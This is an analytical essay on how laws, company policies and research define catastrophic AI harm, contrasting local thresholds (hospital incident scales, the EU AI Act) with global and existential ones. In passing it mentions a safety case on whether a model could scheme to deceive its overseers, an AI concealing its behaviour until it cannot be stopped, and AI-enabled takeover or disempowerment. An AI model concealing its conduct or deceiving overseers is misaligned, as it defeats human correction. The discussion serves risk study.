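# Global and local thresholds in definitions of catastrophic AI outcomes

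## What a catastrophe threshold is for, and what it must specify

A catastrophe threshold, or harm threshold, is the severity at which a law, a company safety policy or a research programme treats harm from artificial intelligence (AI) as catastrophic. Some definitions cover only events that would set back humanity as a whole, while others include the avoidable death of a single patient. Companies use these definitions to decide whether to release AI models, and regulators use them to decide which accidents must be reported.

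A case from surgery falls between the two. In 2021 the medical device company Acclarent added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System, which helps ear, nose and throat surgeons track their instruments inside a patient's head. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, found unconfirmed reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of at least 10 injuries between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients allegedly suffered strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, denies any causal link, and FDA reports are not designed to establish one. In September 2026 a Texas appeals court rejected a petition from Acclarent over redacted documents,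 according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة*, but the ruling did not settle whether the system caused the injuries.

Suppose that the patients are right about the cause. Is a stroke on the operating table a catastrophe?

A hospital can classify harm to a single patient as catastrophic. In the US Department of Veterans Affairs' hospitals for former soldiers, accidents are rated on the National Center for Patient Safety's *Safety Assessment Code (SAC) Matrix*. Its top category, "Catastrophic", covers a patient's death or major permanent loss of function that the natural course of the illness does not explain. Researchers who work on advanced AI often set the threshold much higher. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition by Clymer and colleagues that involves "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths".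 Ten injuries in four years fall far below that threshold and would not appear in any table of world mortality.

Each definition is reasonable for its purpose. Hospitals use the first to prioritize accidents for investigation, and Clymer and colleagues wrote the second for decisions about deploying very capable AI systems.

### Hazard, harm, severity, likelihood and risk

Safety engineers have settled terms for this subject, but Khlaaf (2023) complains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that writers on AI often use them interchangeably. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and harm is the injury or loss itself. If the allegations about TruDi are true, the hazard was a display that could show an instrument in the wrong place, the hazardous event was a surgeon using that display to guide an instrument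 near an artery, and the harm was the stroke.

Severity is how bad the harm is, and likelihood is how probable it is over a stated number of uses or years. Risk combines the two, which is how Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines it. In Khlaaf's worked example, the hazard is a language model that produces text biased against some groups of people. Khlaaf rates its severity "critical", because incitement or discrimination could injure several people, and its likelihood "occasional", a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten.

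The simplest way to combine severity with likelihood is to multiply them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. The result is a single number, which makes risks easy to compare but hides how severe a single event could be. An accident that kills one person every year and a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a thousand people both have an expected toll of one death a year. A limit on expected harm treats the two alike, so anyone who thinks the second is worse needs a separate threshold for severity.

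The Veterans Affairs matrix, by contrast, pairs four levels of severity with four of likelihood and gives each pair a score from 1 to 3. A "Major" event scores 3 only if it is frequent, but a "Catastrophic" event scores 3 at every level of likelihood, even if staff expect it no more than once in 5 to 30 years.

Keeping the terms separate also helps answer a question that Feakins and colleagues raise. They ask whether goal misspecification, a well-known hazard in which the objective developers give a system differs from what they wanted, becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions of dollars. On the engineers' definitions it does not, because an event that can cause harm is hazardous whatever the size of the loss. The harm threshold determines only which possible harms a given policy will deal with. They also ask who decides, which no definition can settle.

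### Harm, risk, capability and compute thresholds

A harm threshold specifies a severity but not a probability. One AI developer's safety framework, for example, describes severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that framework 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance in fully numerical terms, because it attached no probability to any specific risk. The framework therefore doesn't tell readers how large a chance of severe harm the company would accept.

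A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be. The standard example is from aviation, where US regulators limit failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that such thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society but are hard to implement for AI at present. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that, for the vast majority of risks, there is limited systematic evidence on how common and how severe AI harms are. Experts who met at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 also said that frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, keep changing and have no single use for which to estimate a risk. Some of them objected,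 according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds.

Developers therefore mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger safeguards when a model has them, such as the ability to give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Testers can look for these abilities before anyone is harmed. But an ability is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on who can use the model and what protections are in place.

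A compute threshold, which is even cruder, is an amount of training computation above which a model's developer faces extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act has one, and US Executive Order 14110 had one until it was rescinded in January 2025. Developers can forecast the amount before training, which makes it a convenient first filter, but it is a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, report that Koessler and co-authors argued in 2024 for defining thresholds primarily in terms of risk. They worry that estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes may give a very broad range and no clear line. Risk and capability thresholds both depend on a harm threshold. Restricting a model for its knowledge of pathogens, for example, requires some idea of how many deaths would be too many.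 If a policy doesn't state that idea, outsiders cannot tell whether its capability threshold is too strict or too lax.

### The Seoul commitments

The current practice dates from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, accepted voluntary commitments. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to setting thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". If a company cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it promises not to develop or deploy the model. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a parallel statement, in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They planned to identify thresholds for severe risk with companies, academics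 and civil society, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

The company commitments do not specify what "intolerable" means, or to whom. They allow thresholds based on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment context or other factors, provided someone can assess whether a model has crossed them. Each company was to set its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" including its home government as appropriate. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues found that the companies' thresholds differed substantially, had limited justification and often depended on internal tests that outsiders could not check. Setting their own thresholds also gives companies a conflict of interest. Respondents to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warned that companies may underestimate risks, on purpose or not, to stay below a threshold.

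### What a definition is used for

Part of the disagreement over catastrophe comes from the different jobs that people give to one word.

Researchers use definitions to direct attention. Feakins and colleagues note that some definitions leave out lesser harms, such as the psychological effects of a chatbot that flatters its users, to focus the analysis on particular hazards. Such a definition can be imprecise, since it matters little whether a borderline case is included.

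A threshold for deciding whether to release a model must specify more. The public has not yet used the model, so the decision has to rely on forecasts and proxy measures. The severity level also cannot be very low, because a general-purpose model with enough users will probably play a part in someone's death eventually, and a company that refused to accept any chance of a single death could release nothing.

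Incident reporting favors a lower threshold, because the event has already happened, a report takes little effort, and small accidents can give warning of large ones. Hospitals even count events that harmed nobody. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Safety assessment code matrix*, guidance from a Massachusetts patient safety agency, tells staff to rate a near miss by its reasonable worst case, so a suicide attempt that a nurse interrupts is rated "catastrophic".

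Legal duties need wording that a court can apply to evidence. Training a model adds another constraint, because feedback has to apply to particular answers or actions. A grader can see the request and the reply, but not how many people will eventually die because of the reply. A harm threshold therefore has to be turned into a rule about conduct, such as refusing to help produce a pathogen, before it can guide training.

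The EU's AI Act uses different thresholds for different purposes. A "serious incident" includes any malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one person's death. "Systemic risk", the term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, requires a significant impact on the Union market that can spread at scale. That impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on matters such as public health and security. If incidents had to meet the systemic-risk threshold, the authorities might not hear about a hospital death, and nearly every widely used model would count as a systemic danger if leading indirectly to one death were enough.

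### The choices every definition makes

Whatever a definition is for, its drafter has to settle the same questions. A court or a company's lawyers will later settle any that the drafter leaves open.

**Type of harm.** Thresholds usually measure harm in deaths or money, but the AI Act also counts breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents, and the Veterans Affairs scale lists the discharge of an infant to the wrong family. Raman and colleagues define intolerable risk most broadly, including inequality and unwelcome changes to a society's values. Broader definitions are harder to turn into a numerical threshold.

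A threshold must specify an **amount** of harm, and the candidates range from one death to thousands or more. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was not capable enough to deceive its overseers dangerously. The review found no formal definition of severe harm in that argument, whereas a medical equivalent would name specific patient outcomes. In a related paper, DeepMind had left the exact threshold for society to decide. That paper also excluded any harm that happens regularly, which makes severity depend partly on likelihood. Read literally, the definition would stop counting a disaster as severe if it recurred often enough.

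A threshold that counts harms must specify the area and period it covers, because a count means little without both. Ten injuries over four years, for example, could all occur at one clinic in a single week or be scattered across a country.

A threshold must specify whether the harm has to come from one event or can add up across several. Some laws have a single-incident clause, which requires the deaths or damage to come from one incident. Under such a clause, the harms from ten separate operations would not be added together, even if their causes were similar. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's AI safety law, SB 53, counts property damage in this way, whereas estimates of the cost of cybercrime add up a whole year's losses. Raman and colleagues deliberately include harm that builds up through chains of related events.

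A threshold must specify whether harm has to be irreversible to count. Under the AI Act's critical infrastructure clause, a disruption counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. A power cut that ended after a week might therefore fall outside that clause, though any death it led to would still count under another. The hospital scale likewise requires permanent loss of function.

**AI's role.** "Directly or indirectly" is a broad standard, as a case from Brazil shows. 24tv.ua's *Больничный ИИ обвиняют в смерти пациентки* reports that a 32-year-old woman died in 2026 after waiting five days for a transfer to intensive care, and that her family blames an automated system that ranked patients for beds. The system had scored her condition at 6.8 out of 10; the family believes it should have been 10. State officials reply that transfers depend on suitable beds and that the software only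 automated existing procedures. If the family is right, the software harmed her indirectly, by causing a delay that may have been fatal. A definition that required AI to be the direct cause would exclude her death.

### Global and local thresholds

Drafters tend to make these choices in combination. One combination, which can be called a "global threshold", measures harm by its effect on humanity or world civilization as a whole. A "local threshold" is set for one activity, place or community, and marks the harm that is intolerable there, meaning that those responsible will not accept it whatever the benefits. Writers on AI use various other terms for this contrast, and they do not form two organised camps. Many definitions fall between the two, such as those in state laws that start at tens of deaths.

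If the TruDi allegations are true, one stroke with lasting disability was enough to cross the hospital's local threshold. Even ten thousand such strokes would not cross a global threshold. A hospital can set its own local threshold by deciding which outcomes it will not accept, and the operator of a car fleet may reasonably set a different one. A global threshold has to use a measure that makes sense everywhere, such as a share of the world's population.

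## Option one: a single global outcome

Researchers who study worldwide disasters have proposed several global thresholds. Their death tolls differ by a factor of about two hundred, from 10 million people to a quarter of humanity, or about 2.1 billion of today's roughly 8.3 billion people. Other definitions have no death toll and depend on whether civilization has collapsed or humanity has permanently lost its prospects.

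### Definitions by death toll

The low figure comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a collection of essays. Its editors use the term "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They count a disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region of the world escapes it. They exclude one that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake. They see no need yet for a precise cut-off between the two.

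Two later summaries misstate the definition. Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives it as at least roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, which treats an example of a clear case as the minimum. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, place the minimum between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or between $1 billion and $1 trillion in damage. The death figures match the original, but both dollar figures are too low by a factor of ten.

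Global catastrophes are not especially rare by the original figures. Bostrom and Cirkovic list the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, the 1918 influenza pandemic, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, among others. Some of these had little effect on most of the world, so "global" describes the size of the loss more than the area affected.

Other writers set the threshold as a share of the world's population. Atkinson (1999), cited by Baum and Barrett, required the death of at least a quarter of humanity. The report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, set the figure at about a tenth. Its definition, as quoted by ScienceAlert, also includes events that "have a comparable impact", so a disaster can qualify without killing that many people.

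A tenth of humanity is a very high threshold. According to a HuffPost article on the report, the 1918 influenza killed as many as one person in twenty, while the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed closer to one in six. A pandemic that killed one person in twenty today would kill about 415 million people and still not meet the threshold on deaths alone.

A percentage threshold also requires more deaths as the population grows. A tenth of humanity was about 750 million people when the report came out in 2016 and is about 830 million now, so a disaster that killed 800 million would have met the threshold then but would not today.

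### Collapse and existential catastrophe

Some definitions replace the death toll with a description of what humanity would lose. Baum and Handoh defined a global catastrophe in 2014 as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and pushes it into a significantly worse state. Baum and Barrett think this is more meaningful than a number because it gives a reason for concern, which is that beyond some point the systems people depend on stop absorbing the shock. But nobody knows in advance where that point lies. Baum and Barrett also note that the definition leaves out long-term effects, so it covers both a civilization that recovers in fifty years and one that never recovers.

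Existential catastrophes are permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk can be personal, local or global. It is also either endurable, meaning that its victims can recover or cope, or terminal, meaning that it annihilates or irreversibly cripples them. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. They threaten to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In 2020, Toby Ord defined an existential risk more briefly as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

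Existential catastrophe therefore includes some outcomes that people survive and excludes some in which billions die. Journalists have confused existential catastrophe with large loss of life. *Car crash versus mass extinction event* (2016) discusses an article in The Atlantic, "Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely", which based its main point on the report by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. That report defined a global catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, not extinction.

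Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows that the seemingly obvious threshold for an existential catastrophe, human extinction, has to be revised in several ways. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can count as the catastrophe. The end of *Homo sapiens* might not be a disaster if humans evolved into another species or if equally intelligent and sentient successors replaced them. A definition limited to extinction would also exclude a nuclear war after which advanced civilization never returned, or a permanent worldwide dictatorship under which most future people lived badly.

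Greaves therefore uses extinction as a benchmark. Let V be the expected value of humanity's future as things stand, V(C) its expected value if some event C happened, and V(X) its expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X)),

where α is a large fraction below one. In words, the event must destroy most of what extinction would destroy. Suppose that V is 100 and V(X) is 0, and that a world dictatorship would ruin everything unless people overthrew it, which they have a 30% chance of doing with full recovery. V(C) is then 30 and the loss is 70. The dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%, and Greaves regards either value as reasonable.

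### How writers on AI use the definitions

Two papers on AI risk, both dated 23 September 2025, draw on this literature but set different thresholds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the global population across a wide area but still allows eventual recovery, and existential if recovery is impossible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives "several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global social and political order as examples of catastrophic harm, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk.

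Grey and Segerie also use 10%, but they count people affected, not people killed as in the 2016 figure. Mass unemployment is one of their examples, so a person who loses a job to automation counts as affected. They do not apply the threshold strictly. Another example is a cyberattack that cripples one nation's financial system, but only in India or China could such an attack directly affect 830 million people, or 10% of the world's population. They also later describe catastrophic risks as affecting "millions to billions of people".

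The 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people by the estimate Grey and Segerie give, is a useful test of how much the definitions differ.

| Definition | Threshold | At today's population | Does the 1918 influenza count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin | Several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order | Several million deaths | Yes |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion clearly counts | 10 million deaths | Yes |
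| Grey and Segerie | About 10% of humanity affected | 830 million people affected | Yes, as their own example |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | About 10% of humanity killed, or a comparable impact | 830 million deaths | Not on deaths alone |
| Atkinson | At least 25% of humanity killed | 2.1 billion deaths | No |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | No fixed number | No |

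Clymer and colleagues set a lower threshold than all of these, at "thousands of deaths". Bostrom and Cirkovic give a disaster of roughly that size as an example of one that does *not* count. Two people who agree that AI could be "catastrophic" may therefore have in mind outcomes that differ by five or six orders of magnitude.

### Three endpoints and what each must prove

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of the existential end of the scale. It divides existential catastrophe into three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose meaningful influence over their future. The endpoints can overlap, but none is simply a milder degree of another, and each needs its own evidence.

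Extinction means that no members of *Homo sapiens* remain. A disaster that killed billions would not meet this standard if anyone survived. Human populations are widely dispersed, and some depend far less than others on modern infrastructure. Someone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the last survivors as well as what would destroy the cities. A population too small to reproduce is not yet extinct, and predicting that it will die out requires further assumptions about biology and technology.

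For irreversible collapse, Sienicki and Sienicki require an explanation, beyond severe damage to institutions, of why the survivors could never rebuild a viable civilization, even one unlike the present one. A long delay is not sufficient proof, because societies might remain poor and disorganized for centuries and still recover.

Disempowerment can happen without any disaster. Governments and companies might hand over one decision after another to automated systems, each time for good reasons, until nobody could reverse the arrangement. Some writers use the term "accumulative catastrophe" for the broader pattern in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it fails. Delegation alone is weak evidence of disempowerment, since people constantly delegate decisions and take them back. To count as disempowered, people must have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to ever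 regain it. Applying this standard also means judging which kinds of influence matter, and whose.

The probabilities need similar care. Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential risk into outcomes that involve a civilization-scale catastrophe and outcomes that do not:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without catastrophe),

where Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once the catastrophe has happened. They offer no estimates, but invented numbers show why the last term matters. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and humanity has a 95% chance of avoiding every endpoint afterwards, the first term is only 0.5%. If gradual disempowerment has a 1% chance of happening without any catastrophe, the total is 1.5%, and two-thirds of it comes from a route with no great disaster in it. A threshold based on deaths would miss that part entirely.

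Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that the number of deaths cannot measure how severe an existential catastrophe is. A large, healthy population could be permanently powerless, and the survivors of an enormous death toll might rebuild. I find no flaw in this argument, but it makes the threshold much harder to apply, because calling an outcome permanent means making a claim about the entire future.

### The case for a global threshold

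Advocates of a global threshold often argue first that an existential catastrophe is irreversible, whereas a society can repair a power grid and compensate victims. This argument supports only some of the definitions. The 10% threshold includes disasters from which humanity recovers, and Grey and Segerie cite research that found irrecoverable collapse to be extremely unlikely.

Smaller losses can also be irreversible, including a patient's death and the destruction of a people. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives genocide as an example of a local terminal risk. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's classification excludes genocide from existential risks by definition. A defender can reply that the classification sorts risks by scope and does not rank them by moral gravity. This reply is fair but limited, and it weakens the argument from irreversibility,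 which applies to genocide as well as extinction. The global case differs because no unaffected society would remain to shelter survivors, preserve their knowledge or help them rebuild.

After an existential catastrophe, as Grey and Segerie argue, humanity could not learn from the mistake and add safeguards, so prevention has to work the first time. In the foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, the astronomer Martin Rees contrasts this kind of risk with the early days of steam, when an exploding boiler was horrible but the damage had an upper limit. Engineers could study the wreckage and build a better boiler.

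That is plainly true of extinction. It is less true of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, since the survivors would have strong reason to study it. Many large disasters also start small. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) distinguish three stages at which people can act: they can prevent a risk from starting to cause damage, respond before it grows into a global catastrophe, and build resilience so that it does not reach everyone. People can learn from the early stages if they are visible, but an AI system that concealed its behavior until it could no longer be stopped might offer no such lessons. The argument is a good reason to act early, but not a reason to ignore smaller accidents.

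The most ambitious argument is based on the stakes. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, holds that on many theories of value even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value, because the whole future depends on it. Baum and Barrett show how much this argument depends on counting future people by comparing two options. One is certain to save one life, and the other has a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing human extinction. If only people alive today count, the second option saves 0.83 lives on average, slightly fewer than the first. But Earth may remain habitable for about a billion years. If the population stayed at its present size and people lived for 80 years, about 100 million billion people would live in that time, and the second option would save about 10 million of them on average.

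Baum and Barrett still regard the comparison as an open question, because a single death might also have effects that last for a billion years, depending on who dies. They make a similar point against the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in 1984 that the difference between losing 99% of humanity and losing everyone is far greater than the difference between losing nobody and losing 99%. They reply that Parfit assumed the surviving 1% would soon recover, and that if the survivors never did, losing 99% would be about as bad as losing everyone.

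Funders of work on these risks also disagree about the same assumption. GiveWell (2015) described the view that preventing extinction matters overwhelmingly more than preventing lesser catastrophes, because humanity would eventually recover from anything else. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, instead chose to work on both extinction and catastrophes that could kill a significant fraction of the world's population.

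People disagree about the value of future lives. The argument from stakes is straightforward if the goodness of the world is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives. Greaves notes that the implications are less clear if morality concerns the effects on particular people, or if reducing suffering matters much more than adding happiness. People who hold such views may still regard a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. Even someone who gave future generations no weight would have a very strong reason to prevent 830 million deaths.

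Bostrom and Cirkovic also give a more modest reason for considering global risks together, which does not depend on the distant future. Attention and money are limited, and people who study one danger at a time may fixate on whichever gets the most public attention, or adopt a precaution that reduces one risk while increasing another. A common global standard makes it easier to compare risks, and a vague standard works nearly as well for this purpose as an exact one.

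### Objections and replies

A regulator cannot enforce a rule against the outcome after it has happened. In some cases the public might never even know that it had happened. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world with the help of AI and can never be removed, but only its inner circle knows that it is permanent. Everyone else organizes resistance and rationally goes on hoping for the rest of human history. The catastrophe occurs at the takeover, but the public never has the evidence to recognize it.

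The usual reply is that risk is a matter of probability beforehand, so people can make such a takeover less likely without being able to confirm one. This works for setting priorities but less well for release decisions, because testers must link their proxy measures to the final outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the steps for one kind of route: an initial failure has effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, and recovery fails. Evidence for one step does not establish the next, so two experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about the chance of the final outcome.

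Baum and Barrett call the numerical thresholds arbitrary, and nothing special happens when the death toll passes 10%. Greaves defends a vague or arbitrary cut-off for the fraction α on the grounds that the concept itself is vague. Lawmakers also draw arbitrary lines, such as speed limits and voting ages, because a rule needs a line somewhere. Forecasts of AI disasters are so uncertain that moving the threshold from 10% to 8% would rarely change a decision. The choice between 10% of humanity and 10 million people matters much more, and it can't be settled by pointing out that the concept is vague. A drafter has to explain why a disaster on the scale of the 1918 flu pandemic should or should not count.

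Death tolls also leave out the loss of freedom or control. Most of the definitions provide for this. Bostrom and Cirkovic include worldwide tyranny, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include "comparable impact", and Chin adds disruption of the global order. But these additions lack the main advantage of a death toll, which is that people can count it. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency by a number from 0 to 1, but they say that the scale is uncalibrated and does not show how influence is distributed among people, so nobody could use it to tell when a society had crossed a threshold. A definition that combines a death toll with a description of lost control at least covers both kinds of outcome, though courts and companies will argue about the description.

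In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to drawing a sharp line between catastrophic and other harms when defining AI safety as a research field. They argue that many researchers and organizations treat the field as the study of catastrophic risks from future systems, which pushes work on bias, privacy and misinformation to the margins. They would define the field as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.

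Part of their case is that the harms have common causes. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Some catastrophic scenarios, such as AI undermining democracy until people permanently lose political power, are larger versions of harms that other researchers already study. Work on existing systems is also easier to assess. If this work counts as safety research only when someone can link it to a future catastrophe, mostly researchers who already accept the catastrophic view will make that link. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a narrow definition lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

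An obvious objection is that a broader field would neglect the worst outcomes. They answer that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduced harm more effectively than other work. They suspect that it would not be more effective, but they do not compare the two. Anyone persuaded by the argument from stakes will expect it to be.

Their argument is more convincing about research than about law. Whatever falls outside a research field's single boundary may lose funding and attention, but a legislature can enact several thresholds, as the EU did in the AI Act. The difficulty arises when a global threshold is the only one. If a company with no other standard learned that its software had contributed to a patient's death, its own policy might not require a response.

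## Option two: a threshold for each activity

A hospital that wants a rule for its own software needs a local threshold, since a threshold of 830 million deaths is of little use to it. Machine learning researchers have given local thresholds a precise definition because they want systems that can learn a job without ever causing the one kind of harm that nobody will tolerate.

### Events that must not happen even once

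Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2019, first published in 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once. Its example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The definition depends on what people will accept and doesn't mention the number of victims or the fate of society. It also rules out trade-offs, so ten million smooth journeys do not make up for one such crash.

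Ordinary machine learning handles events like this badly. Developers can usually show that a system does well on average in cases like those it trained on, but a car that has driven safely down a million dry streets may still cause a terrible crash on the first icy one. Christiano notes that developers typically can't rule this out without strong statistical assumptions, and offers a model in which weaker assumptions would be enough.

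In the model, an agent (here, the car's driving software) works through a series of episodes, such as journeys. Each episode produces a transcript of everything the agent observed and did, and the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1, perhaps for arriving on time. A judge, which Christiano calls an oracle, can mark any transcript as catastrophic. For a simple system, the judge might be a quality analyst who reads the transcript.

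The judge should mark a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that we have a right to expect the agent to handle them. Suppose a tester feeds a self-driving car's software a video in which pedestrians appear out of thin air a foot from the bumper. The car will hit them, but this doesn't happen on real streets, so the crash does not count.

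The judge can assess invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the car goes on a road. Once the car is driving, there is no time to ask the judge before each turn of the wheel, and the agent has failed if it produces a single catastrophic transcript.

Christiano measures performance by the probability of a catastrophic failure and the total reward if no catastrophe happens. A car that never leaves the garage avoids catastrophe but gets no reward. The goal is to do as well as the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) that never makes a catastrophic decision. In a variant with a separate training phase, catastrophes during training carry no penalty, since a crash in a simulator hurts nobody.

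In principle, a developer could train such an agent by searching every possible environment before each episode for one in which the agent would cause a catastrophe, adding that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeating the search until none is left. This search is far too large to carry out, so Christiano considers replacing it with an adversary, a second AI system that plays the part of the environment and wins if it provokes a catastrophe. The agent acts in the real world only after it has won a set number of these games in a row. The hope is that if the adversary cannot find a situation in which the agent causes a catastrophe, the agent won't encounter one in the real world either. Christiano did not expect this to work without other techniques.

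Later experiments addressed the same concern about rare failures. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler describes a project that left a text generator unchanged and added a classifier to filter its outputs. The system can draw new samples until the classifier accepts one. Ziegler says the accepted output is very probably safe, a weaker claim than Christiano's definition requires.

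### Judging outcomes or judging conduct

Christiano assumes that some policies never lead to a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the post that this assumption fails if the judge looks only at outcomes. An environment that can do anything can produce the fatal outcome whatever the agent does, so no policy would be safe and the problem would have no solution. For example, a child can run out from behind a parked van, too close for any car to stop in time.

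A commenter, rmoehn, replied that the judge sees actions as well as observations, and that the two conditions already deal with such cases. Shah answered that this changes the guarantee. If the judge excuses accidents the agent could not have foreseen, the training prevents only foreseeable catastrophes, whereas the post refers to never letting one happen. Shah thought Christiano should at least have said that the judge needs to be able to do this, and rmoehn agreed. Rmoehn also pointed out that an agent told to prevent every catastrophe would put much of its effort into foreseeing them and neglect its actual job.

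I think Shah is right, and the point applies to any local threshold. An operator can't promise that its cars will never kill a pedestrian, but it can come close to promising that they will never drive 65 on a residential street. The Veterans Affairs hospitals face a similar problem, and their scale excludes deaths explained by the natural course of the illness. A drafter who defines the threshold by outcome alone must either add a clause about conduct or accept that some operators will cross it through no fault of their own. Accepting this makes sense if crossing the threshold only triggers an investigation, but less sense if the operator loses its license.

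Judging conduct also requires a competent judge. People can recognize reckless driving, but a powerful AI system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to them. Christiano's answer is a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training. Hospitals and car companies do not have such a team available.

### Irreparable harm and the product of many risks

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm. Its examples include bioterrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure, but also serious medical errors, robotic vehicle crashes and discriminatory prison sentences. This differs slightly from Christiano's definition, which depends on what people will accept. Surgeons sometimes amputate a leg to save a life, which is irreparable but acceptable, and a bank may refuse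 to tolerate a theft that it could repay in full.

Their agent works in rounds. In each one it sees a situation and then either acts or asks a mentor, such as a human doctor who supervises an AI doctor. Let μ₁ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the first round, μ₂ the chance of avoiding it in the second if the first went well, and so on. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product

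μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

and the agent's goal is to make this product as large as possible.

Most learning theory works with sums rather than products, but a sum can be the same whether or not a catastrophe is certain. Suppose one system is perfectly safe in the first round and certain to cause a catastrophe in the second, while another has a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round. The chances of avoiding catastrophe add up to 1 for both systems. Multiplying them gives 0 for the first system, which is certain to cause a catastrophe, and 0.25 for the second, which has a 25% chance of getting through both rounds without one.

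Averages are misleading for the same reason. In standard theory, a learner succeeds if its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Suppose a system handling 10,000 cases has a 1% risk of catastrophe in each, and improvements cut this to 0.1% by the time it handles a million. The average risk falls tenfold, but the expected number of catastrophes rises from 100 to 1,000. Even a risk of one in a million per case leaves a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in a million cases. For the overall danger to disappear, the risk per case has to fall faster than the number of cases rises. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total shortfall, not just the average, to approach zero.

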